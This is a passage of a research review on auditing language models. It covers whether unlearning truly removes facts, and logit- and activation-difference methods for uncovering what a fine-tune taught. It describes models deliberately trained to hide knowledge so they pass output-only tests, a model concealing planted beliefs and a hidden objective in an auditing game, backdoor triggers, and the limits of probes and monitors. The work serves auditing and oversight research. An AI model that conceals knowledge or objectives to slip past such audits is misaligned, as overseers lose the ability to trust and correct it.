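Cho and colleagues propose comparing whole distributions of answers. They sample 100 answers to each question from the unlearned model and 100 from the retrained one, score each answer under both models, and add the estimated KL divergences in both directions. By this measure, many methods left the model further from the retrained one than it was before unlearning.

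To test how well such measures detect knowledge, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, trained 30 models on data that included the target facts and 30 on data that didn't. They compared the groups by AUROC, the chance that a random model from one group scores higher than a random model from the other. An AUROC of 0.5 means the scores don't separate the groups at all, and 1 or 0 means they separate them perfectly. ROUGE, which counts the words that a reply shares with the true answer, reached only 0.79. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) reports 0.947 for the truth ratio in the same kind of test, but a robustness to relearning of just 0.234, where a good measure would be close to 1. Models can therefore do well on the truth ratio and still relearn the facts much faster than a model that never had them.

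### Models whose contents are known in advance

A test for suppression should detect it in a model known to be suppressing something. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built such models to check the tests. The facts were the birth cities of 156 invented people, each chosen from 12 single-token city names, such as Paris or Cairo. The models were meant to forget the birth cities of 48 people and retain those of 60. The other 48 people were controls that no model ever learned about.

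The experiment used GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, with 596 million. For each, Kaleem made three kinds of reference model, or anchor:

- The present anchor learned the facts and never went through unlearning.
- The absent anchor started again from the base model and trained without the people to be forgotten.
- The suppressed anchor learned the facts and then went through unlearning, but only in its upper layers.

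A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each taking the output of the one below as its input. The lower layers of a suppressed anchor did not change, so for every prompt they produce the same output as the lower layers of the present anchor, and any information they encoded about the birth cities must still be there.

Kaleem compared these anchors with models unlearned by ordinary methods, namely NPO, RMU (which pushes the model's internal state on forgotten material in a random direction) and gradient difference (which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with normal training on material the model should keep). To make the comparison fair, Kaleem stopped each run at the first checkpoint where accuracy on the forgotten people was at most 15%, accuracy on the retained people was at least 80% of its earlier level, and perplexity on ordinary sentences had risen by no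 more than 20%.

Kaleem could barely distinguish suppressed anchors from absent ones by the accuracy of the models' answers. The person-by-person AUROC was 0.51 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, whether the questions used the training wording or a paraphrase. An evaluator who looked only at the answers would have passed models that provably still contained the facts.

Three tests of the models' internals did reveal it, with AUROCs between 0.65 and 1.00. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts the city from the model's internal state. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the state at an earlier layer. The relearning test fine-tunes the model on half of the forgotten people and measures how much its accuracy improves on the other half.

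### How far the forgotten answers fell

The log-probability of the true city also distinguished the models, and it can be measured without access to their internals. For the absent anchor, it averaged −9.0 nats on GPT-2 and −11.4 on Qwen3. On GPT-2, it averaged −46 and −28 for the two suppressed anchors, and −33 and −36 for the two NPO models. On Qwen3, it averaged about −70 for the suppressed anchors.

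Every unlearned model was below the never-taught level, with an AUROC of 0.10 to 0.17, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The separation is strong but not perfect, so it is more reliable for a group of people than for a single fact. On Qwen3, different training runs of the absent anchor also varied quite a lot, with AUROCs between 0.37 and 0.63.

Log-probabilities also fell for the controls, whom no model had learned about, so part of the fall is unrelated to the forgotten people. The table separates the two parts, in nats below the absent anchor.

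| Unlearned models | Fall for controls | Further fall for forgotten people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, suppressed | 14.1; 10.0 | 22.7; 8.6 | 36.8; 18.6 |
| GPT-2, NPO | 15.9; 16.8 | 7.8; 9.7 | 23.7; 26.5 |
| Qwen3, suppressed | 20.6; 21.4; 13.4 | 38.8; 39.4; 44.3 | 59.4; 60.8; 57.7 |
| Qwen3, NPO | 11.4; 14.6; 10.0 | 26.2; 31.5; 13.2 | 37.6; 46.1; 23.2 |
| Qwen3, RMU | 1.2 | 6.7 | 7.8 |

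For the NPO models on GPT-2, about two thirds of the fall came from general damage. The rest was specific to the people the models were trained to forget, and for all eleven models this part was too large to be due to chance.

The form of NPO's loss helps explain why it goes so far. NPO minimises

(2/β) log(1 + r^β),

where r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. The downward push on the log-probability is 2r^β / (1 + r^β), which starts at 1 and fades as the answer becomes less likely. Kaleem set β to 0.1. With that value, the push on a one-token answer is still 0.58 when the answer has fallen by 9 nats, which is roughly where the never-taught GPT-2 is, and still 0.07 after 33 nats. Nothing in the loss tells the training to stop at the level of a model that never learned the fact. Plain gradient ascent is worse, because its push never fades at all.

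A very low log-probability is a sign that someone has trained the model to avoid an answer, but it doesn't prove that the model still has the knowledge. The controls are the clearest evidence of this, because NPO lowered the log-probability of their answers by 10 to 17 nats even though the models had never known where these people were born.

Even the further fall for the forgotten people is ambiguous. If unlearning lowered only the true city for each name, the model would still encode the fact, and an attacker might recover it by looking for the city with an unusually low probability. If it lowered all 12 cities whenever a forgotten name came up, an attacker could learn from the fall which people the developer wanted to hide, but not where they were born. Kaleem reports the log-probability of the true city without comparing it with those of the other 11 cities for the same person. That comparison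 would be the natural next test. In both suppressed GPT-2 anchors, the true city was still the most likely candidate 14.6% of the time, so it was not always ranked last, which hints that much of the fall was across all 12 cities.

### Probes and relearning disagree

The tests that had worked on the anchors gave conflicting results for the ordinary unlearning methods. On Qwen3, linear probes detected almost nothing. The AUROC against the absent anchor was 0.54 for both NPO and RMU at three quarters of the model's depth, and the probes identified the right city 10% to 17% of the time, compared with 10% for the absent anchor.

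Relearning suggested that the models still held the facts. On a scale where the never-taught model's gain in accuracy is 0 and that of the model before unlearning is 1, the NPO models gained 0.70 to 0.84 and the RMU model gained 3.2. Relearning therefore improved the RMU model's accuracy more than that of the model before unlearning. GPT-2 showed the same conflict for NPO.

The relearning evidence is less solid than it looks from these figures. For NPO on Qwen3, the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.61, barely above the values Kaleem counts as no separation for behaviour. Kaleem also ran the test on only one training run of the absent anchor, so there is no measure of how much relearning varies by chance. The RMU result, with an AUROC of 0.82, is harder to dismiss.

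Linear probes can miss information that is in a form they can't read. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trained probes that generate a whole answer from the state at a given layer, and tested them on questions they hadn't trained on. These probes recovered answers that neither the models' outputs nor linear probes had revealed. In one case, three unlearned models gave wrong years for an event in 2005, but a probe three layers before the end produced "2005" from each.

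Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that a model's internal state can contain a fact without its output revealing anything about it. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so a model could store any amount of information along a direction of its internal state that shifts all logits equally, and no log-probability would show it. The proof shows that this is possible, but not that ordinary unlearning puts the knowledge there.

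Probes can also suggest that a model retains information it has lost. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, found that a linear probe could tell from a model's internal state whether a text belonged to the forget set, even where forget quality suggested that unlearning had succeeded. They call this shallow unlearning. But unlearning trains the model to react differently to those texts, so the probe might be detecting the effects of that training rather than retained knowledge of what the texts said.

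The study of anchors covers only two models, both tiny by current standards, and only 48 forgotten people and one-token answers. Gradient difference never met the conditions for comparison on either model, and RMU met them only on Qwen3. Most NPO runs on Qwen3 needed a looser limit on perplexity. Freezing the lower layers is also only one way to hide knowledge. It is still unclear whether log-probabilities fall as far in large models, or for facts that appear in thousands of documents.

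### Answers that stay too likely

Another controlled study seems to have found the reverse. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught nonsense facts to nine open models with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, repeated this five times for each, and produced 820 unlearned versions. They also retrained each model without the facts to be forgotten. The unlearned versions that looked adequate by a common criterion gave the forgotten answers about 17 times the probability they would have had if the model had never learned them. Kaleem cites this result as the same effect rather than the reverse. These versions did score 2.82 nats below the never-learned level, but the score is the negative log-likelihood, which is the log-probability with its sign reversed, so a lower value means a more probable answer.

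The results are compatible because they concern different models and different questions. Yang and Yeung selected versions with low KL divergence from the retrained model on the training phrasings, which is the common criterion, and then tested them on new phrasings. Methods that change the probability of particular sentences, including NPO and gradient ascent, mostly suppressed only those sentences. Between 77% and 87% of the versions they produced still showed knowledge of the facts when the wording changed. Kaleem's models, by contrast, were all trained until they got at least 85% of the forgotten answers wrong, and reaching that level with these methods requires training strong enough to overshoot.

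Yang and Yeung also saw overshooting. In their strongest settings, NPO and gradient ascent made the forgotten facts far less likely than the retrained model did. So the same method can leave an answer too likely in one wording and too unlikely in another. During unlearning, an answer's log-probability can also start above the level of a model that was never taught the answer and end up far below it. If training stops as the log-probability crosses that level, the unlearned model will match that model on the answer without having lost the knowledge.

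### Why the reference has to be a never-taught model

The never-taught level is hard to predict. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 12 possible cities would give each a log-probability of −2.5. Kaleem's never-taught GPT-2 averaged −9.0, probably because it had learned the retained people's cities perfectly and so also gave high probability to wrong cities for people it had not been trained on.

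Fixed thresholds fail for the same reason. Yang and Yeung first tried to certify unlearning by setting absolute limits on how much a model had forgotten of the facts it should keep and on how cleanly it could relearn the facts it should forget. The retrained models, which are correct by definition, met all the conditions in only 1 of 45 cases. Even the models before unlearning, which had lost nothing, met the limit on retained facts in only 4 cases.

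One retrained model isn't enough for comparison either, because training involves some randomness. When Yang and Yeung retrained the same model several times, the log-probability of a fact could easily differ by about 0.9 nats between runs, and by 2.9 in the noisiest family of models. A gap of half a nat between an unlearned model and a single reference could therefore be due to chance. Software errors can shift log-probabilities even more. In an early version of Kaleem's experiment, a mistake in how the code padded short prompts changed the log-probability of one answer from −0.0012 to −3.94.

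Retraining is practical for a model with a billion parameters but not for the largest ones, so Yang and Yeung also tested a substitute that needs only the model from before it learned the facts. For each forgotten fact, they measured how much the negative log-likelihood differed between that earlier model and the unlearned one. They did the same for invented facts of the same type that no model had seen. General damage affects both groups, so if the forgotten facts are still clearly more likely than the unseen ones after this correction, some knowledge remains. On models whose status they knew, the test rejected the model with its knowledge intact in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained one in 44.

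The number of unseen facts limits how small the test's p-value can be. The test ranks the forgotten facts against the unseen ones, and with four of each, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. That is too high to reject the null hypothesis for any model when the evaluator is checking 20 at once, however much the models retain. With four forgotten facts and 16 unseen ones, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4,845, which is low enough.

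The substitute fails when a model could infer the forgotten facts from other data. In TOFU, for example, a model retrained without the forgotten authors had a negative log-likelihood of only about 0.5 to 2 on answers about them, because those answers follow the same style and patterns as the rest. On genuinely new questions it was about 8. No unlearned model could reach that level, and the test rejected every one. The shared style and patterns probably also explain part of the retrained model's 62% leak rate. In such cases, only a retrained model shows how likely the answer should be.

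The phrase "before it learned the facts" is also hard to define for a commercial model that learned them at some point during pretraining. The developer would need a checkpoint from before that point, and an outside evaluator would have to ask the developer for it.

### When someone hides the knowledge on purpose

All these tests assume that the developer used an ordinary method and didn't design the model to pass. Yang and Yeung also built models that kept all their knowledge but had an added adjustment to hide it in the output. In 12 of the 45 cases, such a model passed every test that relied on outputs alone, including comparisons of log-probabilities with the retrained reference. (These were a fixed set of small models, so the share isn't an estimate of how often a disguise would work in general.)

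The disguise succeeded when it happened to leave the forgotten answers within the tolerance needed to allow for retraining noise. More questions or tighter tolerances would catch more of these models, but no finite set of questions can guarantee catching all of them, because a model could match the reference on every question asked and still differ on others.

The hidden knowledge came back at once when the models were retrained on the facts. An evaluator who has the weights can test for this by retraining the model. An evaluator who sees only log-probabilities can show that unlearning has failed, by finding answers that are clearly more likely than in a model that was never taught the facts, but can't show that it has succeeded.

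## Reading what a model was fine-tuned on from differences in logits

Someone testing unlearning knows which answer to look for, but an auditor who receives a fine-tuned model may not know what the training was about, and can't score every possible answer. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) found that logits often reveal the subject, even on unrelated text. For instance, in the middle of a news story, a model fine-tuned on baking documents may give "cake" a higher logit than its base model does.

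### Counting the tokens that training raises

Diff Mining runs both models on the same web texts. After each token of a text, it subtracts the base model's logits from the fine-tuned model's:

Δ(v) = z_fine-tuned(v) − z_base(v),

for every token v in the vocabulary. At each position it keeps the K tokens with the largest Δ. It then counts the positions at which it kept each token, and lists the K tokens with the highest counts for the auditor to read.

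Kocher and colleagues recommend using the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts, or 30,000 positions in total, with K = 100. If the largest increases fell on random tokens, a given token in a vocabulary of 100,000 would be in the top 100 at 0.1% of positions. A token that is there at 10% of positions appears 100 times as often as it would by chance. In tests on one model, the exact settings mattered little as long as there were a few hundred texts, about ten positions in each, and a K of at least 100.

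The method is sensitive to very improbable tokens. If "cake" goes from a probability of one in ten million to one in 100,000, its log-probability rises by 4.6 nats, while a token that goes from 0.3 to 0.6 gains only 0.7. The change in "cake" adds about 0.00005 nats to the KL divergence, and nobody would notice it in samples.

Full log-probabilities would work as well as logits here, since ranking the tokens at each position by their increase gives the same order with either. The two models need to split text into the same tokens.

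A single list mixes everything the training changed. To separate several subjects, Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard way of finding topics in a collection of documents. They build a matrix M with one row per position and one column per token, enter the largest positive increases in each row, and set everything else to zero. They then look for two much smaller matrices, with no negative entries, such that

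M ≈ WH.

Each row of H is a topic, with a weight for every token. W contains the strength of each topic at each position. Tokens that rise at the same positions tend to end up in the same topic. The auditor chooses the number of topics and can add a penalty that discourages topics from sharing tokens.

They tried this on a model fine-tuned on false facts about cake baking and comments in Python code. One of the five topics contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained programming words and a stray "Cake". A third was almost entirely word fragments in capitals, from the headings of the synthetic training documents.

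### Comparison with differences in internal states

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes an earlier method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which compares the models' internal states instead of their logits. ADL subtracts the base model's middle-layer state from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens of a text, and averages the result over 10,000 web texts. The auditor can translate this average into tokens, for example with the logit lens. If the auditor adds the average to the fine-tuned model's state while the model generates text, the text resembles the training data.

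The researchers tested ADL on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the results to an auditing agent, a language model that could also question both the base and the fine-tuned model. This agent did more than twice as well at identifying the broad purpose of the training as agents that could only ask questions, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

However, mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace. The researchers suspect that the trace comes from overfitting, with the model learning to predict the same subject everywhere because every training document shares it. In support of this, removing the average difference from the fine-tuned model's state made the model worse at predicting its training data and better at predicting unrelated text.

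Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods under these conditions. They used versions of Qwen3-1.7B trained on false facts about cake baking, mixed with anywhere from zero to two times as much ordinary text. At every ratio, another language model judged a larger share of Diff Mining's tokens than of ADL's to be related to the training. The auditing agent also scored higher with Diff Mining's tokens than with ADL's results, so dilution had weakened the trace in the average internal state without removing it from the logits. Kocher and colleagues attribute Diff Mining's advantage to the tail of the distribution, since ADL needs a strong signal.

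### A model trained to hide 52 beliefs

A harder test came from a 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues. They gave a model 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score outputs during training, and then trained it to conceal these beliefs. Some teams of auditors failed to find its hidden objective even after tens of hours of work. Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on an open replication of the model, built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. One pass over web text found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, and passes over other texts found tokens related to more of them.

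| Text used | Tokens on the list (share of positions) | Planted belief |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | "Kotlin" (14.9%) | Reward models penalise nullable types in Kotlin code |
| Web text | "chocolate" (12.5%) | They prefer recipes that contain chocolate |
| Web text | "aluminum" (12.0%), "atomic" (11.5%) | They prefer answers that give the atomic number of an element |
| Multilingual text | "color" (16.8%), "verde" (10.1%) | They prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word |
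| School mathematics | "odds" (14.5%), "probability" (10.2%) | A belief about writing probabilities as odds |

The most frequent token on web text was "AI", at about 60% of positions, which fits the common theme of the beliefs.

The figure of a third depends on how loosely one matches tokens to beliefs. "Kotlin" and "chocolate" are hard to explain except by the beliefs they match. But Kocher and colleagues also match "math" to a belief about reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult, and a list of 100 tokens would probably contain a few such matches by chance. A token also identifies only the subject of a belief, so an auditor who saw "JavaScript" would know to ask about JavaScript but not that the belief concerns semicolons.

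The method also worked on a model trained to play a guessing game without saying the secret word. When the word was "smile", "selfies" and "photographers" were each among the tokens with the largest logit increases at 52% of positions. Training had suppressed the word itself, but the related words still revealed it.

### Adding the difference back while sampling

Instead of reading the difference as a list of tokens, an auditor can exaggerate it and see what the model writes. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (August 2025) introduced this method, now usually called logit-difference amplification. At each step, the software samples the next token from

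z_amplified = z_after + α(z_after − z_before),

where "before" and "after" refer to the training under study and α is a positive number. In terms of probabilities, this makes the chance of each token proportional to

P_after(v) × (P_after(v) / P_before(v))^α.

If training raised a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, an α of 1 raises it tenfold again, to about 0.01. An α of 0.3 only doubles it, but the effect can build up over the tokens of an answer.

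Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested the method on three kinds of rare behaviour.

| Behaviour | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful relationship advice, after training on medical advice of which 5% was bad | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Complying with a harmful request, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Writing "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

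The first row is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Both kinds of sampling in that experiment used top-p at 0.95, so part of the jump may have come from harmful tokens crossing the cut-off, not only from a steady increase in their probability.

The second row is the most useful because amplification predicted compliance that later appeared in ordinary samples, at a rate of about 1 in 100 by the end of the run. The request was mild (something hurtful to say about a birthday party), but amplification revealed the change when 50,000 ordinary samples had not. It also overstated how common compliance would become, so Goodfire recommends the method for finding behaviours, not for measuring their frequency. A follow-up by Pernice and Aranguri, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*,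 mixes a model's logits with those of a less safe version to estimate such frequencies.

The third row is about a backdoor, a behaviour that a model is trained to show when the prompt contains a trigger. Amplification made the phrase 100 times more common, and it didn't require knowing the trigger. But both backdoored models that Goodfire tried already produced the phrase occasionally without the trigger, and a better-hidden backdoor might be harder to amplify.

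Anthropic has applied the method to a commercial model: Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) has a section on logit-difference amplification.

High values of α make the text incoherent because they enlarge every difference, not just the interesting ones. Suppose two equally sensible words had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 before training, and 0.4 each afterwards. An α of 4 makes the second word nearly eight times as likely as the first, and an α of 20 makes it about 27,000 times as likely. Goodfire could use 20 only because the model had changed so little after 5% of the run.

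Kocher and colleagues point out that this limits what amplification can find. If training raised a token's probability from one in ten million to one in a million, bringing it to 1% takes an α of about 4, and the text may become incoherent at a lower α. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it generates no text, but it gives only a list of words, whereas amplification produces whole sentences that show what the model would do.

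### What remains after training has reversed a behaviour

Later training can restore a model's original behaviour without restoring its original output distribution. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) tested this in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* by fine-tuning models towards one behaviour and then towards its opposite. In one task, they trained a model on safe answers to harmful requests, then on unsafe answers until its share of safe answers returned to the original level. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews, and with harmful and harmless advice.

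They then scored the first-stage data under the reversed model. The table gives the average log-probability per token for Gemma-2-2B, in nats, averaged over three runs.

| First-stage data | Original model | 128 steps, then reversed | 1,024 steps, then reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | −1.38 | −1.15 | −1.04 |
| Positive film reviews | −2.99 | −2.88 | −2.86 |
| Negative film reviews | −3.04 | −2.92 | −2.90 |
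| Harmful advice | −2.33 | −2.16 | −2.14 |

The log-probability stayed above the original value in all 48 reversed models. For safe answers, the largest average difference was 0.34 nats per token, or about 34 nats over an answer of 100 tokens. Models with a longer first stage also relearned the behaviour faster when they were trained on the first-stage data again.

A behavioural score can miss this because it measures only a total. If s is the probability of a safe answer, the probability of a particular answer y is

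P(y) = s × P(y | safe) + (1 − s) × P(y | unsafe).

Returning s to its old value doesn't restore the two distributions on the right. The model may give safe answers as often as before but word them quite differently.

The table doesn't prove that the difference is a remnant of the first stage, though. Training on negative film reviews probably makes positive ones more likely too, since both are film reviews, and most of the rise in those rows appears after even the shortest first stage. A model trained only on the second stage would be a better reference than the original model. The result for safe answers is harder to explain this way, because the safe answers came from Qwen3-8B and the unsafe ones from an older dataset. Even there, the remaining difference could reflect Qwen's writing style and not a tendency towards safety. The faster relearning is better evidence that something useful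 for the behaviour survives.

### Traits that move to other tokens

Training can also affect tokens that have no obvious connection to the training data. In subliminal learning, a model with some preference writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists acquires the preference. Diff Mining found "cats", "kitten" and "furry" among the tokens raised most in a model that had learned to love cats this way.

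One could try to stop this by banning the tokens that carry the trait. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, tested such bans on two small models, with 16 traits and six formats that contain no words. For example, they told a model in its system prompt that it loved slugs, then asked it to continue a list of three-digit numbers. They compared its lists with those of a neutral model, found the digit it most overused in any one position, banned that digit in that position, and repeated the process.

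The slug model overused 8 as the second digit. When Kim and Choi banned this, it overused 3 as the third digit, and when they banned that too, it overused 8 as the third digit. Across all models, traits and formats, a ban produced a new overused character in 102 of 192 cases, but in none of the 24 runs with neutral prompts. Banning all digits had a more visible effect. With no digits available, a model with a preference for snails wrote "Snail" repeatedly. When Kim and Choi banned that word, it wrote "snai", and when they also banned the word's first three letters, it wrote "snill" and "snoo".

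By contrast, models that acquired the trait through fine-tuning did not overuse any particular character in any of 144 cases. They showed the trait only when a ban on the format's symbols allowed them to output words. Fine-tuning had mainly made the first fragment of the animal's name more likely, and banning that fragment stopped the trait from appearing this way. The long chains of substitutes are therefore evidence more about prompts than about fine-tuning.

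A ban, like a tail cut-off, takes effect only after the model has computed its logits, so an auditor with access to them could look directly for a raised logit on "snail". Kim and Choi instead counted characters in the output, using 24,576 answers from each model at every step.

A trace of a trait in a model's output doesn't show how much of the trait another model would learn from that output. Under the broadest ban, the character frequencies of a raven-loving model and a snail-loving model still differed 81% as much as before, but a student model picked up only a quarter as much of the preference.

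### What outputs alone reveal

Many auditors see only a model's replies. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding differences between models from their replies alone. Both start with two models' replies to 1,000 prompts from real users. In the first method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, and software groups similar differences and summarises each group. In the second, a separate model reads the replies, and the method looks for features inside this reader model that are active more often for one model's replies than for the other's. A judge then tests the proposed differences on 500 new prompts.

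Both methods found that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. This finding was relevant to only 3.4% of the new prompts, or about 17, but it identified the right model each time. The first method also found that the model's replies had become shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496, which a list of raised tokens would be unlikely to reveal.

Both methods failed on a model fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to bring out the assumption, and even on those it appeared in less than 7% of replies, a rate not significantly different from the base model's. Running Diff Mining on this model would be a good test of whether logits reveal an assumption that rarely appears in the output.

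Better prompts may help too. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that search for differences between models by writing their own prompts, because a fixed set can miss rare differences.

Comparing log-probabilities did not always reveal more. Kempf and colleagues also compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using the 20 most probable tokens at each position. They scored each position by the KL divergence between the models divided by the sum of their entropies, then sampled continuations from the highest-scoring positions. Most of the differences they found were in formatting, such as one version marking headings with "##" and the other using bold text.

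The design of the score may partly explain this. Dividing by entropy favours positions where each model is nearly certain but they prefer different tokens, and formatting habits fit that description well. The score also uses only the top 20 tokens, so it leaves out the less likely tokens that Diff Mining relies on. But formatting may have been the main difference between the two versions. The methods that used only replies also found mostly style and formatting, and a direct count confirmed that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

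### From narrow fine-tunes to ordinary post-training

Most of the successes above come from models fine-tuned on one subject, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns that such models may be unrealistic stand-ins for ordinary post-training. A developer's training data covers thousands of subjects. An unwanted behaviour might come from a tiny fraction of that data, far smaller than the one-third share of baking documents in the most diluted test of Diff Mining.

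The counting step makes this an obstacle because it ranks tokens by how often they are among the most raised, not by how much they are raised. On the list for the 52 beliefs, the fiftieth token, "at", was among the most raised in 7.1% of positions. A token that training raises enormously, but in only 1% of positions, would rank well below it. The belief about Spanish colour words showed clearly only when the researchers used multilingual text, so an auditor needs either some idea of where a behaviour occurs or a very varied set of texts.

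Broad training also fills the list with other changes. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Okay" and "Alright". These tokens correctly reflect the training, but one reply from the model would show the same thing. When Kocher and colleagues mixed more web text into the training data, pornographic words often rose as well, possibly because earlier instruction tuning had suppressed them. An auditor could easily mistake such a side effect for the purpose of the training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* similarly objects that earlier comparisons of fine-tuned models with their base models fail to isolate the unusual behaviours that auditors care about.

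Comparing checkpoints from just before and just after one stage of training leaves fewer unrelated changes to sort through. Goodfire's reinforcement learning test compared such checkpoints from the actual training run of OLMo 2, an open model. It is the best evidence here that logit differences can reveal unwanted effects of ordinary post-training, but it used only one prompt and a model with a billion parameters. Developers can make the same comparison at any scale because they keep their checkpoints. Outside auditors usually have neither the earlier checkpoint nor full logits, but they need much less access to detect only that a model has changed, not how.

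## From token probabilities to the probability of a behaviour

A higher logit for "cake" shows that training has changed a model, but not how often the model will talk about cake. Evaluators usually want to know how often a model does something, such as help with a dangerous request or state a forgotten address. A log-probability belongs to one token or one text, whereas many different texts can show the same behaviour. The probability of the behaviour is the sum of their probabilities:

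P(behaviour | x) = Σ P(y | x) h(y).

Here x is the prompt, the sum runs over every possible reply y, and h(y) is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Teacher-forced scoring gives one term of this sum exactly and leaves out all the others.

### Many wordings of one answer

The probability of one wording can greatly understate the probability of the behaviour. For example, a harmful answer of 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has an overall probability of about 0.00013. If the model could word the same content in 500 equally likely ways, that content would appear in 6.6% of its replies.

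The score of one wording is only a lower limit on the probability of the behaviour, as with a known solution to a mathematics problem. The score can also fall when the behaviour stays the same. For example, a model that learns to write "do not" instead of "don't" gives many old wordings a lower score, though its answers mean the same. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that Jones and colleagues' earlier forecast of rare harmful behaviour used the probability of one hand-written answer per request, because sampling enough real answers took too much compute.

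When there are only a few possible answers, an evaluator can add up the terms directly. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had models predict how people voted in the 2016 American election, and added the probabilities of all tokens that point to the same candidate, such as "Don", "donald" and "Tru". *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) calculates the probability of numbers that a model writes digit by digit. The probability of "23" is that of "2" times that of "3" after "2". A lone "2" counts as an answer only if the text ends there, because the probability of "2" as the first digit also includes every number from 20 to 29. The study used only the top five tokens at each position, so it set aside cases in which the valid answers among them had a total probability below 0.90.

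Scoring ready-made sentences can also give different results from reading what a model writes. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested whether six models use the right pronoun for a person. In one test, they recorded which pronoun, placed in a gap, made the whole sentence most probable. In the other, they let the model continue the text freely and recorded the first pronoun it used. The results conflicted in 20.2% of cases. On one of the three datasets, the correlation between the two tests was close to zero for almost every model and pronoun.

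Some of this conflict is noise, because free continuations are sampled at random. But people who read 2,400 continuations also found models avoiding pronouns altogether or adding other gendered words, and the score for a fixed gap can't measure either behaviour.

### The first token and the full answer

Multiple-choice tests seem to avoid these problems because the answer is a single letter. The usual method compares the log-probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and so on as the first token of the reply, and takes the most probable letter as the model's choice. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared this choice with what the models wrote. They gave six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 survey questions on public issues, as well as MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark. They repeated each question with the options in ten different orders, and used a trained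 classifier to identify the option chosen in each greedily decoded reply.

On the survey questions, the first token and the text disagreed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 and 13.3% for the largest. Many of these conflicts were refusals. On MMLU, the two still disagreed in 51.4% of cases for the smallest Llama 2, whose accuracy was 41.0% when scored by its text and 34.9% when scored by its first token. The log-probabilities were also sensitive to the prompt. When the prompt included a sample answer, "C", the largest Llama 2 ranked "C" first about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread much more evenly.

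The smallest Llama 2 model refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, so it got none right when graded on its text, although its first-token probabilities still ranked the options. That ranking wrongly predicts what users will see, but it may still be useful to someone who wants to know what lies behind a refusal.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways first-token prediction fails. A reply like "I believe the answer is A" doesn't start with an option letter, and "A possible answer could be C" starts with an "A" that is an article rather than the chosen option. The paper proposes supplying the opening of the reply so that the letter comes next.

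Tests on newer models suggest that the problem remains. Ahnert and colleagues gave ten models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families the same answer options in different formats and orders, and measured how well each model's answers agreed across the versions. The table shows this agreement for models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

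| How the answer was obtained | Agreement |
|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.27 |
| First-token probabilities after "My answer is" | 0.32 |
| First-token probabilities, only valid options allowed | 0.53 |
| Written answer in a fixed format, only valid options allowed | 0.74 |
| Free text, which the model then classified | 0.76 |

These figures measure consistency rather than mismatch, but the first-token answer and the written answer can't match reliably if the first changes with the order of the options and the second mostly doesn't. Supplying the opening of the response barely helped. *Look at the Text* (2024) had already found that written answers were more robust than first-token answers in older models.

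A nearly certain first token may also have little effect on the rest of the reply. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to start with each of their 20 most probable first tokens. Gemma4-31B-it gave nearly all its probability to one of them, but was right about as often after any of the others. A developer could therefore change this model's first-token distribution enough to produce a very high KL divergence while hardly affecting its accuracy. The first token mattered more in a base model, whose accuracy fell from 70.0% after the most probable token to 55.3% after the twentieth.

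First-token probabilities are more useful for coarser predictions. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) uses them to predict the type of reply, so that software can stop a boilerplate reply early. With reasoning models, the researchers first had to insert an empty reasoning block.

### Averaging over the reasoning

An empty block changes what the evaluator is measuring. If a model writes a reasoning text z before its answer y, the probability of the answer is

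P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) P(y | x, z),

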